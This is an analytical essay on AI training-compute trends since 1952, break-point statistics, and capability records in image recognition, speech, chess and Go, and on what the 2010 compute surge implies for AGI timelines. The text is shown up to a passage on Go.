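# Training compute surged around 2010 and measured AI capability did not clearly follow: what the mismatch says about when AGI will arrive

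## Inputs, capabilities and what counts as a break

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), that developers use to train an AI system. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated that it doubled roughly every 20 months before about 2010 and roughly every six months afterwards. No general measure of what AI systems can do shows an equally clear change then. The best-documented acceleration in general capability came about fourteen years later. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the AI trends research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that it happened in April 2024. The mismatch matters for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) because some of them treat the growth of compute as evidence in its own right.

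Sevilla and colleagues cited research that ties the capabilities of AI models to their scale, so they called compute "a quantifiable proxy for the progress" of machine learning research. If compute were a close proxy, tripling its growth rate should have affected capability. Either it did and the measures are too poor to show it, or capability is less closely tied to compute than they implied.

### The quantities

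An input is a resource used to build AI systems, such as the compute for a training run or the money that pays for it. Inputs have grown so much that analysts measure the growth in orders of magnitude (OOM). One OOM is a factor of ten, such as a rise from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP. Growth of 0.3 OOM a year means doubling every year, since ten to the power 0.3 is almost exactly two. Compute grew by about 0.2 OOM a year before 2010, or a factor of about 1.6, and by about 0.6 OOM a year afterward, or a factor of about 4.

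A capability measure is a number for what systems can do, such as the share of images a classifier mislabels. Single tests make poor long-run records. Epoch AI explains that a benchmark distinguishes models only in the middle of its score range, because bad and very bad models both score about 0% on a hard benchmark, while good and very good models both score close to 100%. Models now move through that middle range quickly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), addresses this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The method gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and it assumes that scores follow an S-curve as a model's capability passes the benchmark's difficulty.

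The statistical model determines the units of such an index. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of someone whose chance of outscoring you on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% to 88%. Those percentages are equal steps along a logistic curve, the usual S-curve in models of this kind, but they do not show that the person gained one unit of mathematical ability and then another. Because capability, unlike compute, has no natural unit, rescaling the axis can make a change of slope in a capability series appear or vanish.

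Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given performance. Developers raise it by finding better methods. Epoch AI estimated that the same capability needs about a sixth as much training compute each year, so a result that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP one year would take 10²⁴ the next. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. A developer who uses four times as much compute, with methods three times as efficient, has twelve times the effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency add.

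### Slope breaks and level breaks

Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, and a break is a point where a single straight line stops fitting the data. A slope break is a lasting change in the growth rate. A level break is a one-off jump, after which the old rate may resume.

A hypothetical compute series starts at 10¹⁰ FLOP and grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. In year 10, either the growth rate triples to 0.6 OOM a year and stays there, or a richly funded project raises the series by 2 OOM at once and growth then continues at 0.2 OOM a year.

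| Year | No break | Slope break in year 10 | Level break in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 10¹² | 10¹² | 10¹⁴ |
| 15 | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| 20 | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ |

In year 15 the two broken series have the same value, so nobody could tell them apart from that year's figure alone. After that they diverge quickly. If some achievement needs 10¹⁸ FLOP, the unbroken series reaches it in year 40, the series with a level break in year 30, and the series with a slope break in year 20. A level break makes every later target arrive a fixed number of years sooner, while a slope break saves more years the more distant the target is. This is why forecasters care so much about which kind of break they are looking at.

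Real compute data contain both changes of slope and jumps. Sevilla and colleagues found a change of slope around 2010 but no noticeable jump. The very large systems that companies began to train in late 2015 started two to three orders of magnitude above the earlier trend.

### How a break test works

People see kinks in almost any chart, so statisticians test for a break by comparing fits. They fit one straight line to the whole series, then fit two lines that change over at some date, trying many dates and keeping the one that gives the smallest squared error. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026), a paper on climate data, explains that splitting the sample can never increase the squared error, because two lines with equal coefficients reproduce the single line. A closer fit is therefore not evidence of a break until the analyst has accounted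 for the two-line model's extra flexibility.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a common way to charge for it. For a fitted trend,

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + p ln(n),

where n is the number of observations, RSS is the sum of squared errors and p is the number of parameters that the analyst has to estimate. The first term falls as the fit improves and the second rises with each parameter; the analyst prefers the model with the lower total. One line has two parameters, an intercept and a slope. Two lines that meet at the break have four: an intercept, two slopes and the date of the break.

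Epoch AI ran this comparison on the 17 models that had successively set the highest ECI score. The single line scored 50.4 and the two-segment fit 47.0. With 17 points, the two-segment fit gets the better score only if it reduces the squared error by at least 28%, and the published scores imply a reduction of about 41%. Epoch AI translates the difference in scores into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the data are 5.7 times as probable if the trend broke as if it did not, which is decent support for a break but well short of proof.

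The threshold for a break depends heavily on the amount of data. With 100 data points, a break has to reduce the squared error by 9%, but with 11 it has to reduce it by 35%. Suppose a test score rises by one point a year for five years and by one and a half points a year for the next five, with yearly readings scattered around the trend by about a point. Progress has sped up by half, but the change in slope accounts for only about 15% of the squared error around a single line, so whether the statistical test detects it depends mostly on random scatter in the readings.

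Two studies illustrate this. *The utility of joinpoint regression for estimating population parameters* simulated populations whose growth rate changed at a known time, and the estimates varied about five times as much when the change was small. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives AI models five attempts to submit working code. However, the series had only about a year of results from before reasoning models arrived, which left "limited statistical power to detect a break".

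For these reasons, the lack of a detected break in capability around 2010 is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. If capability responded to the compute surge, but by less than compute itself changed, the break would be the kind that tests miss most easily. The data in Epoch AI's test of the ECI begin in December 2021, so they can't show whether a break occurred in 2010. A break in compute is much easier to detect, because Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be right within a factor of two, which is 0.3 OOM, or half a year's growth at the later rate.

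Break tests can also find breaks that don't exist. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* proves that when a trend accelerates smoothly, a break test will still reject a single line with probability approaching one as the data accumulate. *A Selective Review on Information Criteria in Multiple Change Point Detection* reports simulations in which the standard BIC found too many breaks. So when two lines fit better than one, we can safely conclude that a constant rate does not fit, but not that anything in particular happened on the estimated date.

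### From a change of pace to AGI

People who point to a break usually treat three claims as one: that a series sped up, that the process behind it changed, and that the new process leads to AGI. Statistical methods can test only the first.

A break date is weak evidence about causes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the start of the faster trend at about February or March 2024. Step-by-step reasoning before answering may not explain the change, because o1-preview, the first model to do this natively, came out only in September, and several models without that ability were already on the faster trend. But the fitted date may be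 a few months off, in which case reasoning could still be the explanation, so the time horizon data can't settle the question.

The case that a new era in training compute began around 2010 rests largely on historical events. Sevilla and colleagues chose that year because researchers by then commonly trained large models on graphics processors, a few deep neural networks had reached highly competitive results, and speech-recognition groups were turning to deep learning. Their estimated growth rates barely changed when they started the era in 2012 instead.

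In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) treats a change of process as the start of a new regime, meaning a period for which earlier failure to build AGI is very weak evidence about the chance of success. He takes 1956 as the natural starting point, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which most accounts treat as the beginning of AI research. Someone who regards deep learning as a fresh start could count from about 2010 instead and treat more than five decades of earlier failure as uninformative.

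That move removes evidence against AGI but adds none for it. Deep learning could be a distinct process, advance far faster than earlier methods, and still level off before reaching AGI. A process could also reach AGI at a steady rate, without any break.

By AGI, Davidson means software that matches the best humans at practically all mental work and costs no more than paying a person to do the same job. A program that proved theorems better than any mathematician but could not manage a long negotiation would not qualify, nor would one that did everything well but cost ten times the human wage. Neither training compute nor an index of benchmark scores directly measures the distance to that standard.

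### The outside view and two readings of the surge

A forecaster can take an inside or an outside view of when AGI will arrive. *Inside vs. outside view* illustrates the difference with an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in which the task is to predict how long a team will take to design a curriculum. A forecaster taking the inside view studies the team and its plans, while one taking the outside view looks up how long earlier teams took to do similar work. A prior is the probability someone assigns before considering a given body of evidence. An outside-view prior for AGI is therefore a probability based on comparable technologies, the effort so far and the growth of inputs, before any judgement about how close current systems are to AGI.

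Davidson imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956 and receives only yearly figures on the inputs to AI research and the news that nobody has built AGI yet. He asks what probability that person should give to AGI by some later date, and his central answer was about 8% by the end of 2036. The isolated forecaster would have seen compute surge after 2010 but no benchmark results, and so could not have noticed the mismatch between inputs and capability.

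On one reading of the surge, faster growth in compute raises the chance of AGI even without a visible jump in capability, though a jump would be further evidence. Nobody knows how much compute AGI requires, but each additional order of magnitude (OOM) covers more of the range of possible requirements. A field that gains 0.6 OOM a year moves through that range three times as fast as one that gains 0.2.

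The rival interpretation is that the surge reflects only a temporary rise in spending. Sevilla and colleagues note that before 2010, training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Growth several times faster than that is hard to sustain without ever larger budgets, and budgets cannot outgrow the economy forever. Once budgets level off, compute will grow more slowly, and a forecast that extended the fast rate indefinitely will have predicted AGI too early.

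These readings conflict less than they seem to. Compute still grows rapidly until the surge ends, so a limit on spending limits the first argument without refuting it. How much of the argument holds depends on how much further budgets can rise and how reliably more compute improves capability.

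## The change in training compute and spending around 2010

Larger budgets account for most of the faster growth in training compute after 2010. Chips kept improving at about their old pace, while spending on a typical notable training run roughly tripled every year. The evidence for the size of the change is strong, but its date is much less certain.

### The record from 1952 to 2022

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone machine learning systems and estimated the compute used in each one's final training run. Where a paper did not report the figure, they calculated it from the operations in the model's architecture or from the training time on graphics processors (GPUs). They excluded a few systems that used unusually little compute for their time, then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute. Only 19 of the systems in the fits date from before 2010, about one for every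 three years.

Training compute doubled every 21.3 months across those 19 systems, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 29 months. Across the 98 systems from 2010 to early 2022, it doubled every 5.6 months, with an interval of 5.0 to 6.2. Without the very largest systems, the later figure is 5.6 to 5.7 months. The early and late intervals are far apart, so the finding that growth sped up holds despite the small early sample. The rounded rates, 0.2 OOM a year before and 0.6 to 0.7 after, slightly understate the change. The doubling times correspond to 0.17 and 0.65 OOM a year, so the growth rate nearly quadrupled.

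The early trend line rises from 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952 to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP at the end of 2009, almost ten orders of magnitude in 58 years. The later one rises from 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10²² FLOP, almost eight orders of magnitude in twelve years. If compute had kept growing at the old rate from 10¹⁵ FLOP, a typical milestone system of 2022 would have used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, but it actually used around half a million times as much.

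The two trend lines nearly meet, as they should if only the growth rate changed. The later line starts two to five times higher than the earlier one ends, depending on which systems the fit includes, and growth at the later rate covers that gap in about a year.

Other breakdowns of the data show a similar pattern. Among systems that set a new record for compute, the doubling time fell from 19.9 months before 2009 to 7.2 months between 2009 and 2016, although only seven systems set records in the second period. From 2009 onwards, compute doubled every 6.0 months in vision and every 4.8 months in language. Systems that play games showed no consistent trend, and the interval for them was wide enough to include a decline in compute.

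### How certain the date is

Sevilla and colleagues divided their data at 2010 and fitted each part separately. They did not search for the year that fitted best, so the 2010 breakpoint has no confidence interval.

The usual alternative start date is 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network for classifying images, far outperformed earlier techniques in the ImageNet competition. Their appendix on the start date argues that each of AlexNet's distinguishing features had appeared earlier. Neural networks at least as large had existed since the early 2000s, researchers were training image-recognition networks on GPUs by 2006, and networks about as deep appeared in 2010.

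These are good reasons for dating the start of deep learning to 2010, but compute may not have started growing faster in the same year, because researchers can adopt a method some time before anyone pays to scale it up. The data don't narrow the date much either, since the growth rates are similar whether the boundary is set at 2010 or 2012. Moving it to 2012 shifts seven systems into the early period and changes the early doubling time from 21.3 to 19.6 months and the later one from 5.6 to 5.7 months.

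### Why earlier estimates disagreed

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018) had estimated much faster growth, with compute doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than tenfold a year, across 15 systems from 2012 onwards. Amodei and Hernandez looked for well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, so their series followed the most compute-intensive systems more closely than it followed typical milestones.

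In 2019 Sastry and colleagues added ten papers from before 2012 and found a doubling time of about two years between 1959 and 2012. They aimed to estimate compute for these older systems only to within an order of magnitude, but their result is close to Sevilla and colleagues' early rate. They noticed that AI winters, when interest and funding collapsed, had little effect on the compute that learning systems used. They attributed the slow early growth to limits on how much compute those systems could use and on how much people would pay to scale up experiments.

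Three years after OpenAI's analysis, Lyzhov argued in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that the trend had ended almost as soon as OpenAI published it. The compute of the largest run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system DeepMind announced in 2017. Returning to the trend line would have required training a model with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, which Lyzhov estimated would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

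Sevilla and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's fast rate by restricting their own data to the same years. Across the 31 systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero, another DeepMind game-playing system, training compute doubled every 3.7 months. They gave two possible explanations for the apparent slowdown that followed. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, or companies may have started a separate line of very large, expensive systems in late 2015. The new line would have made growth look faster while it was emerging and slower once it was established.

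They preferred the second explanation because the jump seemed to reflect a drastic change in funding. But they picked out the large systems by eye before finding a numerical threshold that selected them, and they said they were not confident in the distinction. Other thresholds gave similar growth rates, but that does not show that the two groups are different.

Lyzhov was right that compute had fallen below OpenAI's line, but the pause did not last. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI's table of training runs lists it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 68 times GPT-3's total. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, compute grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year, which is close to the trend since 2010 and much slower than the rate OpenAI had found.

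### The slowdown around 2018

Epoch AI tested the trend again using 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, more than three times as many as Sevilla and colleagues had for the years after 2010. Training compute for these models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6), or about 0.61 OOM a year, almost the same as the earlier estimate.

The analysis compared a single exponential with three alternatives: a bend, a bend with a jump, and hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. On the BIC, where lower is better, the single exponential scored 1,351.9, against 1,354.5 for hyperbolic growth and 1,358.1 for the bend. This advantage is small, and when Epoch AI resampled the data, the bend came out ahead 42% of the time, so a change in the growth rate after 2010 remains possible for notable models as a whole.

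The evidence for a change in growth is clearer for frontier models, which Epoch AI defined as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Their compute grew 5.3 times a year over the whole period, but a model in which growth slowed to 4.2 times a year around the start of 2018 fits much better, reducing the BIC from 222.4 to 201.5. This 21-point improvement is six times as large as the one that supports the 2024 acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The plausible range for the date of the slowdown is still wide, from October 2016 to August 2019.

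Those figures exclude AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them raises estimated growth before 2018 and lowers it afterwards, to 3.3 times a year if the two segments of the fit must meet, or 4.4 if there can be a jump between them. The fit with a jump has the better BIC. These two systems can therefore change the estimated growth of the frontier by about a fifth.

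Even the compute used to train those two systems is uncertain. Lyzhov's comparison implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, but Epoch AI's later table lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 300 times less. The later figure may leave out the simulated games. The same table lists a training cost of $600,000, which looks far too high for so little compute compared with other systems of the time. Anyone using the years 2015 to 2018 to show that compute surged or stalled should first check how AlphaGo is counted.

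Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the earlier, faster growth used up a "compute overhang". Between 2010 and 2018, researchers ran experiments that were small compared with the computing power they could have used. Once they saw that deep learning improved with scale, they could quickly increase training compute by assembling more existing GPUs. Training runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to build.

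The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 is a less likely cause because the slowdown probably began before the shortage. Sevilla and colleagues had suggested the shortage as a reason for the slow growth of the largest systems they studied. They also pointed to the difficulty of splitting a model across many processors, which fits the overhang explanation better.

If there was an overhang, part of the growth before 2018 was a one-off catch-up that forecasts should exclude. But an overhang cannot fully explain the break around 2010, because frontier compute still grew by 0.62 OOM a year after the slowdown, more than three and a half times the rate before 2010. The slowdown also counts against the idea that compute has accelerated smoothly since the 1950s and that people only noticed around 2010. A hyperbolic curve fits frontier compute after 2010 much worse than an exponential does.

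### How systems get into the record

All these series depend on which systems the researchers included. Sevilla and colleagues required a system to learn from data, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also needed more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important performance record or a significant deployment. Recent papers have had little time to gather citations, so the researchers chose systems from 2020 onwards subjectively.

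The authors expected a larger sample to make the break slightly bigger. Extra papers would mostly describe cheaper experiments, which are easier to find for recent years than for the 1960s. Adding low-budget systems only near the end of the early period would lengthen that period's doubling time. In the later period, the largest systems had grown more slowly than the rest, so giving more weight to ordinary systems would shorten the doubling time.

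A bias in the other direction is also possible. If large training runs became a good way to set records after 2010, choosing systems that set records would increasingly favor those that used the most compute. Training compute would then grow faster among notable systems than in ordinary research. This matters for any claim that the whole field changed pace, but less for a forecast of AGI, which is more likely to depend on the largest runs than on typical ones.

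Coverage is best for the models trained with the most compute. Epoch AI warns that, well below the frontier, the number of published models could easily be four times the number it projects from notable models. Commercial systems of any size are harder to include because their developers often do not publish enough information to estimate the training compute.

### Cheaper chips, larger budgets and longer runs

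Training compute can grow because each dollar buys more computation or because developers spend more. On a logarithmic scale these two contributions add, so subtracting the growth in hardware price-performance from the growth in compute gives the growth in spending.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, put the growth of price-performance for machine learning GPUs at 0.14 OOM a year, or a factor of about 1.4. For the years before 2010, Moore's law can serve as a rough substitute: doubling every two years is 0.15 OOM a year. The subtraction then gives the following, in OOM a year:

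| Systems and period | Growth of compute | Growth of price-performance | Left for spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone systems, 1952–2009 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Notable models, 2010–2024 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Ten largest, after about 2018 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

On these figures, spending on a typical training run grew by around 5% a year before 2010 and must have tripled every year afterwards. This spending growth accounts for more than three-quarters of the growth in compute after 2010 and almost all of the increase in its growth rate.

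The subtraction is rough, partly because Moore's law describes the density of transistors, not the price of computation. It also leaves out one-off savings, such as the switch from ordinary processors to GPUs and, later, to less precise arithmetic. But even if these savings had together made computation another hundred times cheaper between 2010 and 2024, spending would still have had to more than double each year.

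Direct estimates of training costs give similar growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* covers 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 and finds that the cost of the final run rose by 0.49 OOM a year, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.56. One of its trend lines rises from about two cents in mid-2009 to about $80,000 in mid-2022. Some agreement with the table is expected, because that line was derived from compute and the general trend in GPU prices. Such growth was possible because spending started so low that a researcher could triple the budget many times before cost became an obstacle.

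Cottier and colleagues offer a better check because they looked up prices for the chips used to train 41 frontier models. For each run's hardware cost, they counted only the value the hardware lost during the run. With hardware losing value at 0.14 OOM a year, a run that occupies a cluster for 100 days costs about 9% of the cluster's value, plus electricity. By this method, the cost of frontier training grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Cloud rental prices gave costs about twice as high but nearly the same growth, a factor of 2.5 a year.

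A factor of 2.4 a year is 0.38 OOM, somewhat less than the 0.48 in the table. The difference may come from Google's TPUs, specialised chips whose cost Cottier and colleagues had to estimate because Google does not sell them. Excluding models trained on TPUs raises the growth rate to 0.47 OOM a year. The difference may also arise because the price-performance figure ignores gains from less precise arithmetic, so the subtraction attributes too much growth to spending. Under either estimate, spending accounts for the larger part of compute growth. An earlier estimate for large-scale systems, in Epoch AI's study of dollar costs, was only 0.2 OOM a year, but its interval ran from 0.1 to 0.4.

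Longer training runs account for part of these budgets, since using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Epoch AI found that since 2018 the number of chips used to train a frontier model has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of a run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. In logarithmic terms, additional chips supplied about 40% of the growth in compute, longer runs 33% and faster chips 27%. Developers also kept their chips somewhat busier, but Epoch AI had data on this for only 22 models.

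The physical breakdown of compute growth agrees well with the financial one. Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by running time, grew 2.6 times a year, close to the measured growth in cost. The speed of each chip rose about as fast as price-performance. Developers were paying for many more chip-hours at a fairly stable price per hour, and each hour delivered more computation. In more recent data on language models, also from Epoch AI, the length of training runs has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020, though this source of growth has its own limits.

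A training run costs much less than the hardware it requires. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's final run used up $40 million of hardware value and electricity, while the hardware cost $800 million to buy. The hardware kept most of its value and could be used for other work. The cost of buying hardware for such runs grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, about as fast as the cost of the runs.

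### The largest runs up to late 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in late 2026, has the most recent public estimates. It estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. These models had reached the overall compute frontier by about that year. It also estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and that, since 2023, the performance a dollar of chips buys has grown 1.49-fold a year. These two rates multiply to 5.2, so spending still accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in compute.

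The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost about $500 million in 2023 dollars. That is 24 times GPT-4's compute and 12.5 times its cost, a little over two years later. Compute therefore grew 3.9 times a year and cost grew about three times a year, roughly in line with the record since 2010. If cost had grown 2.4 times a year from GPT-4, the run would have cost about $300 million.

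Little public data exists on training runs after Grok 4. If training compute grew fivefold each year, the largest run would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026, but no published estimate confirms that any developer trained a model on that scale. Grok 4 is the only model from after August 2024 in Epoch AI's table of training costs.

The newest model also may not be the one trained with the most compute. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 from earlier that year. Outsiders therefore can't safely infer a model's training compute from its release date, although one smaller model does not end a trend.

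For the closed models of 2026, the evidence is mostly indirect. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raises the possibility that the strong results of Anthropic's Claude Mythos came from an unusually large increase in training compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models). These totals show whether a company had enough capacity for a larger training run, but not how much of it went into any one model.

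A series of final runs also leaves out the preparatory experiments. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024 separated the runs that produced released models from the "derisking runs" that came before. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing the models they studied in detail took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute in total as the final run. If developers shift compute from final runs to experiments, growth in the public series will slow even while their total use of compute keeps growing.

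## Capability records that run through 2010

Only a capability series with data from before and after 2010 can show whether progress sped up along with training compute, and few such series exist. General indices such as the ECI begin after 2018, and ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition, began in 2010. The other evidence comes from speech recognition, chess, Go, and surveys that asked researchers whether their own fields had sped up. Image recognition began to improve faster in 2012, and Go a few years later. Chess ratings jumped in 2008, but their long-run rate of improvement did not change.

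### Image recognition

ImageNet is a large database of labelled images. From 2010, research teams competed each year to write the program that labelled them most accurately. The lowest error rate in 2010 was 28.2%, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* by the research group AI Impacts. It fell to about 26% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet reached 16.4%, while every other team still mislabelled at least a quarter of the images.

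AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures this jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Between 2010 and 2011 the best error rate fell by about 2.4 percentage points. At that pace it would have been about 23.4% in 2012 and would have taken another three years to reach AlexNet's score. The jump equals four years of progress if progress is measured by the logarithm of the error rate, and six if it is measured by the reciprocal. All three figures are below ten years, the threshold AI Impacts uses for a large discontinuity.

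But the estimate of the earlier pace uses results from only two contests. On the simplest of these measures, AlexNet would have been more than six years ahead if the best program of 2011 had scored one percentage point worse, and a year and a half ahead if that program had scored one point better. AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous".

Later results suggest that AlexNet began a faster trend. The error rate fell by only about 8% from 2010 to 2011, then by 36% in the year of AlexNet. Brundage wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* in early 2016 that programs had already passed human level on some ImageNet benchmarks. The better of two human annotators made errors on 5.1% of images, so if this benchmark was one of them, the error rate had fallen by an average of more than a quarter each year since AlexNet. After a one-off jump, the yearly decline would have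 returned to about 8%.

An older image-recognition contest, PASCAL VOC, ran from 2005, and its organisers sometimes tested new programs on earlier years' images so that people could compare results. Grace (2013) noted in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that progress in locating objects was slow in 2011. That gives no sign of a general acceleration in computer vision before AlexNet.

The change in 2012 could still coincide with the break in training compute, because the date of that break is uncertain. AlexNet also depended on the move to GPUs. In a 2013 email that Grace reproduced, the AI researcher Yann LeCun credited AlexNet's success to a very efficient GPU implementation of a well-established method. AlexNet's developers could train it in about a week on one machine, and they spent eight months trying to improve it. GPUs therefore helped them run many experiments as well as train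 a larger network.

Comparing two short intervals can also make it look as if growth in training compute sped up progress when it didn't. Grace examined programs for Boolean satisfiability problems, which look for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. On randomly generated problems, the 25th percentile of the best solving times fell by 6% a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 31% a year from 2009 to 2011. The 75th percentile fell by 23% a year in the first period and 45% a year in the second. Most of these programs search by rules that people wrote and need no large training run, so growth in training compute can't explain why they improved faster.

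### Speech and language

Progress in speech recognition seems to have slowed before it sped up. Grace cites a 2012 study by Roger K. Moore, a speech researcher, who argued that transcription was approaching a limit, with programs still getting 20% to 50% of words wrong in conversational speech. That is good evidence that an expert saw a plateau, but we can't work out from such a wide range how quickly error rates had been falling.

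Earlier work on broadcast news suggests why progress might have slowed. Two studies that Grace cites found that the word error rate fell by a constant amount each time the training data grew by a constant factor. In 2003, Moore had extrapolated similar results and estimated that perfect transcription would need between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings, or about 70 to 1,100 years of continuous speech. With returns like these, progress stalls unless the data grows exponentially or somebody finds a better method.

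The better method was deep learning, but it is uncertain when speech recognition adopted it. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that speech-recognition groups were already turning to it around 2010. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) lists speech last among the fields where deep learning became dominant, after computer vision, word representations, reinforcement learning and machine translation. These accounts could both be right if speech groups adopted neural networks for part of their systems years before using them for the rest.

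By early 2016, according to Brundage, programs had passed human level on some measures of speech recognition, so the plateau Moore described had ended by then, at least on some tests. These accounts do not show which year it ended, or whether error rates fell in one step or began to fall faster.

The records for written language show slow progress up to 2010 but end too early to show much of what followed. Grace lists parsing programs, which work out the grammatical structure of sentences, at 60% to 77% accuracy in 1989, 90% in 1992 and 93.2% in 2008, although the tests differed. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told one of her correspondents that information extraction, which pulls facts out of text, had improved from about 40% accuracy in 1979 to around 65% some 35 years later. He warned that these figures were not comparable either, because the 1979 program was only a small demonstration.

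Grace pointed out that percentage accuracy can make progress look slower than it is when scores approach 100%. Still, a few years into the compute surge, she concluded that machine learning was making steeply diminishing progress on this measure in many areas, with faster progress only on some vision tasks. By 2017, an AI Impacts note on her findings added that machine learning had generally made more progress very recently. If the compute surge helped language systems, most of the benefit probably came after 2013.

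### Chess

Game ratings go back much further. On the Elo scale, the difference between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the difference in points. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2019. That average comes from one straight line fitted to ratings from the whole period, so it can't show whether the pace changed.

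Ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another, are more useful for that. Grace found fairly smooth progress of about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the association's ratings from 1984 to 2018 and reports one notable break, a jump in 2008 equal to four years of normal progress.

Some of that jump came from new computers. In 2008 the association doubled the processor speed of its test machines and quadrupled the number of cores, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points, equivalent to more than two years' progress. A much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Two other rating lists also showed large jumps around then, even though their test hardware stayed the same, so part of the improvement must have come from software.

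Grace found no further progress in the top chess ratings between the 2008 jump and 2013, a period that covers the first years of the surge in training compute. Growth later resumed. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, found that the leading program, Stockfish, gained 379 or 631 points between 2013 and 2021, depending on the measure, or 47 to 79 points a year. Averaged over the 13 years after the 2008 jump, the gain was roughly 30 to 50 points a year, no faster than before. This calculation combines different rating lists, so it could hide a modest change but is unlikely to hide a tripling.

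Chess is a poor test of whether training compute drives capability, because Thompson and colleagues measured the compute a program uses to search through moves while it plays. They found that this compute grew by 0.14 OOM a year, close to Moore's law. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, so growth in compute corresponds to about 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year. If chess compute had grown by 0.6 OOM a year after 2010, as training compute did, the same relationship would have produced about 145 points a year.

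That relationship may overstate the effect of compute. Ratings, compute and software all improved together for decades, so a line fitted to ratings and compute counts some of the gains from better software as gains from compute. Thompson and colleagues found that compute explained 88% of the variation in ratings, whereas Grace attributed about half of progress to hardware. The Stockfish comparison separated the effects of compute and software directly by running the 2013 program with eight times as much compute. The program gained 189 points, between 30% and 50% of the improvement up to 2021.

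If better researchers or more funding had accelerated every branch of AI around 2010, chess programs should have improved faster too. They kept improving at a steady pace, which suggests that the acceleration in image recognition came from something more specific, such as deep learning.

### Go and the AlphaGo jump

Go programs improved steadily through 2010 and then improved sharply. Grace estimated that they had gained about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is the unit of handicap that a stronger player gives a weaker one. But progress was uneven from year to year. In one contest against young human players, the record handicap at which a program won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but did not change during another three-year period.

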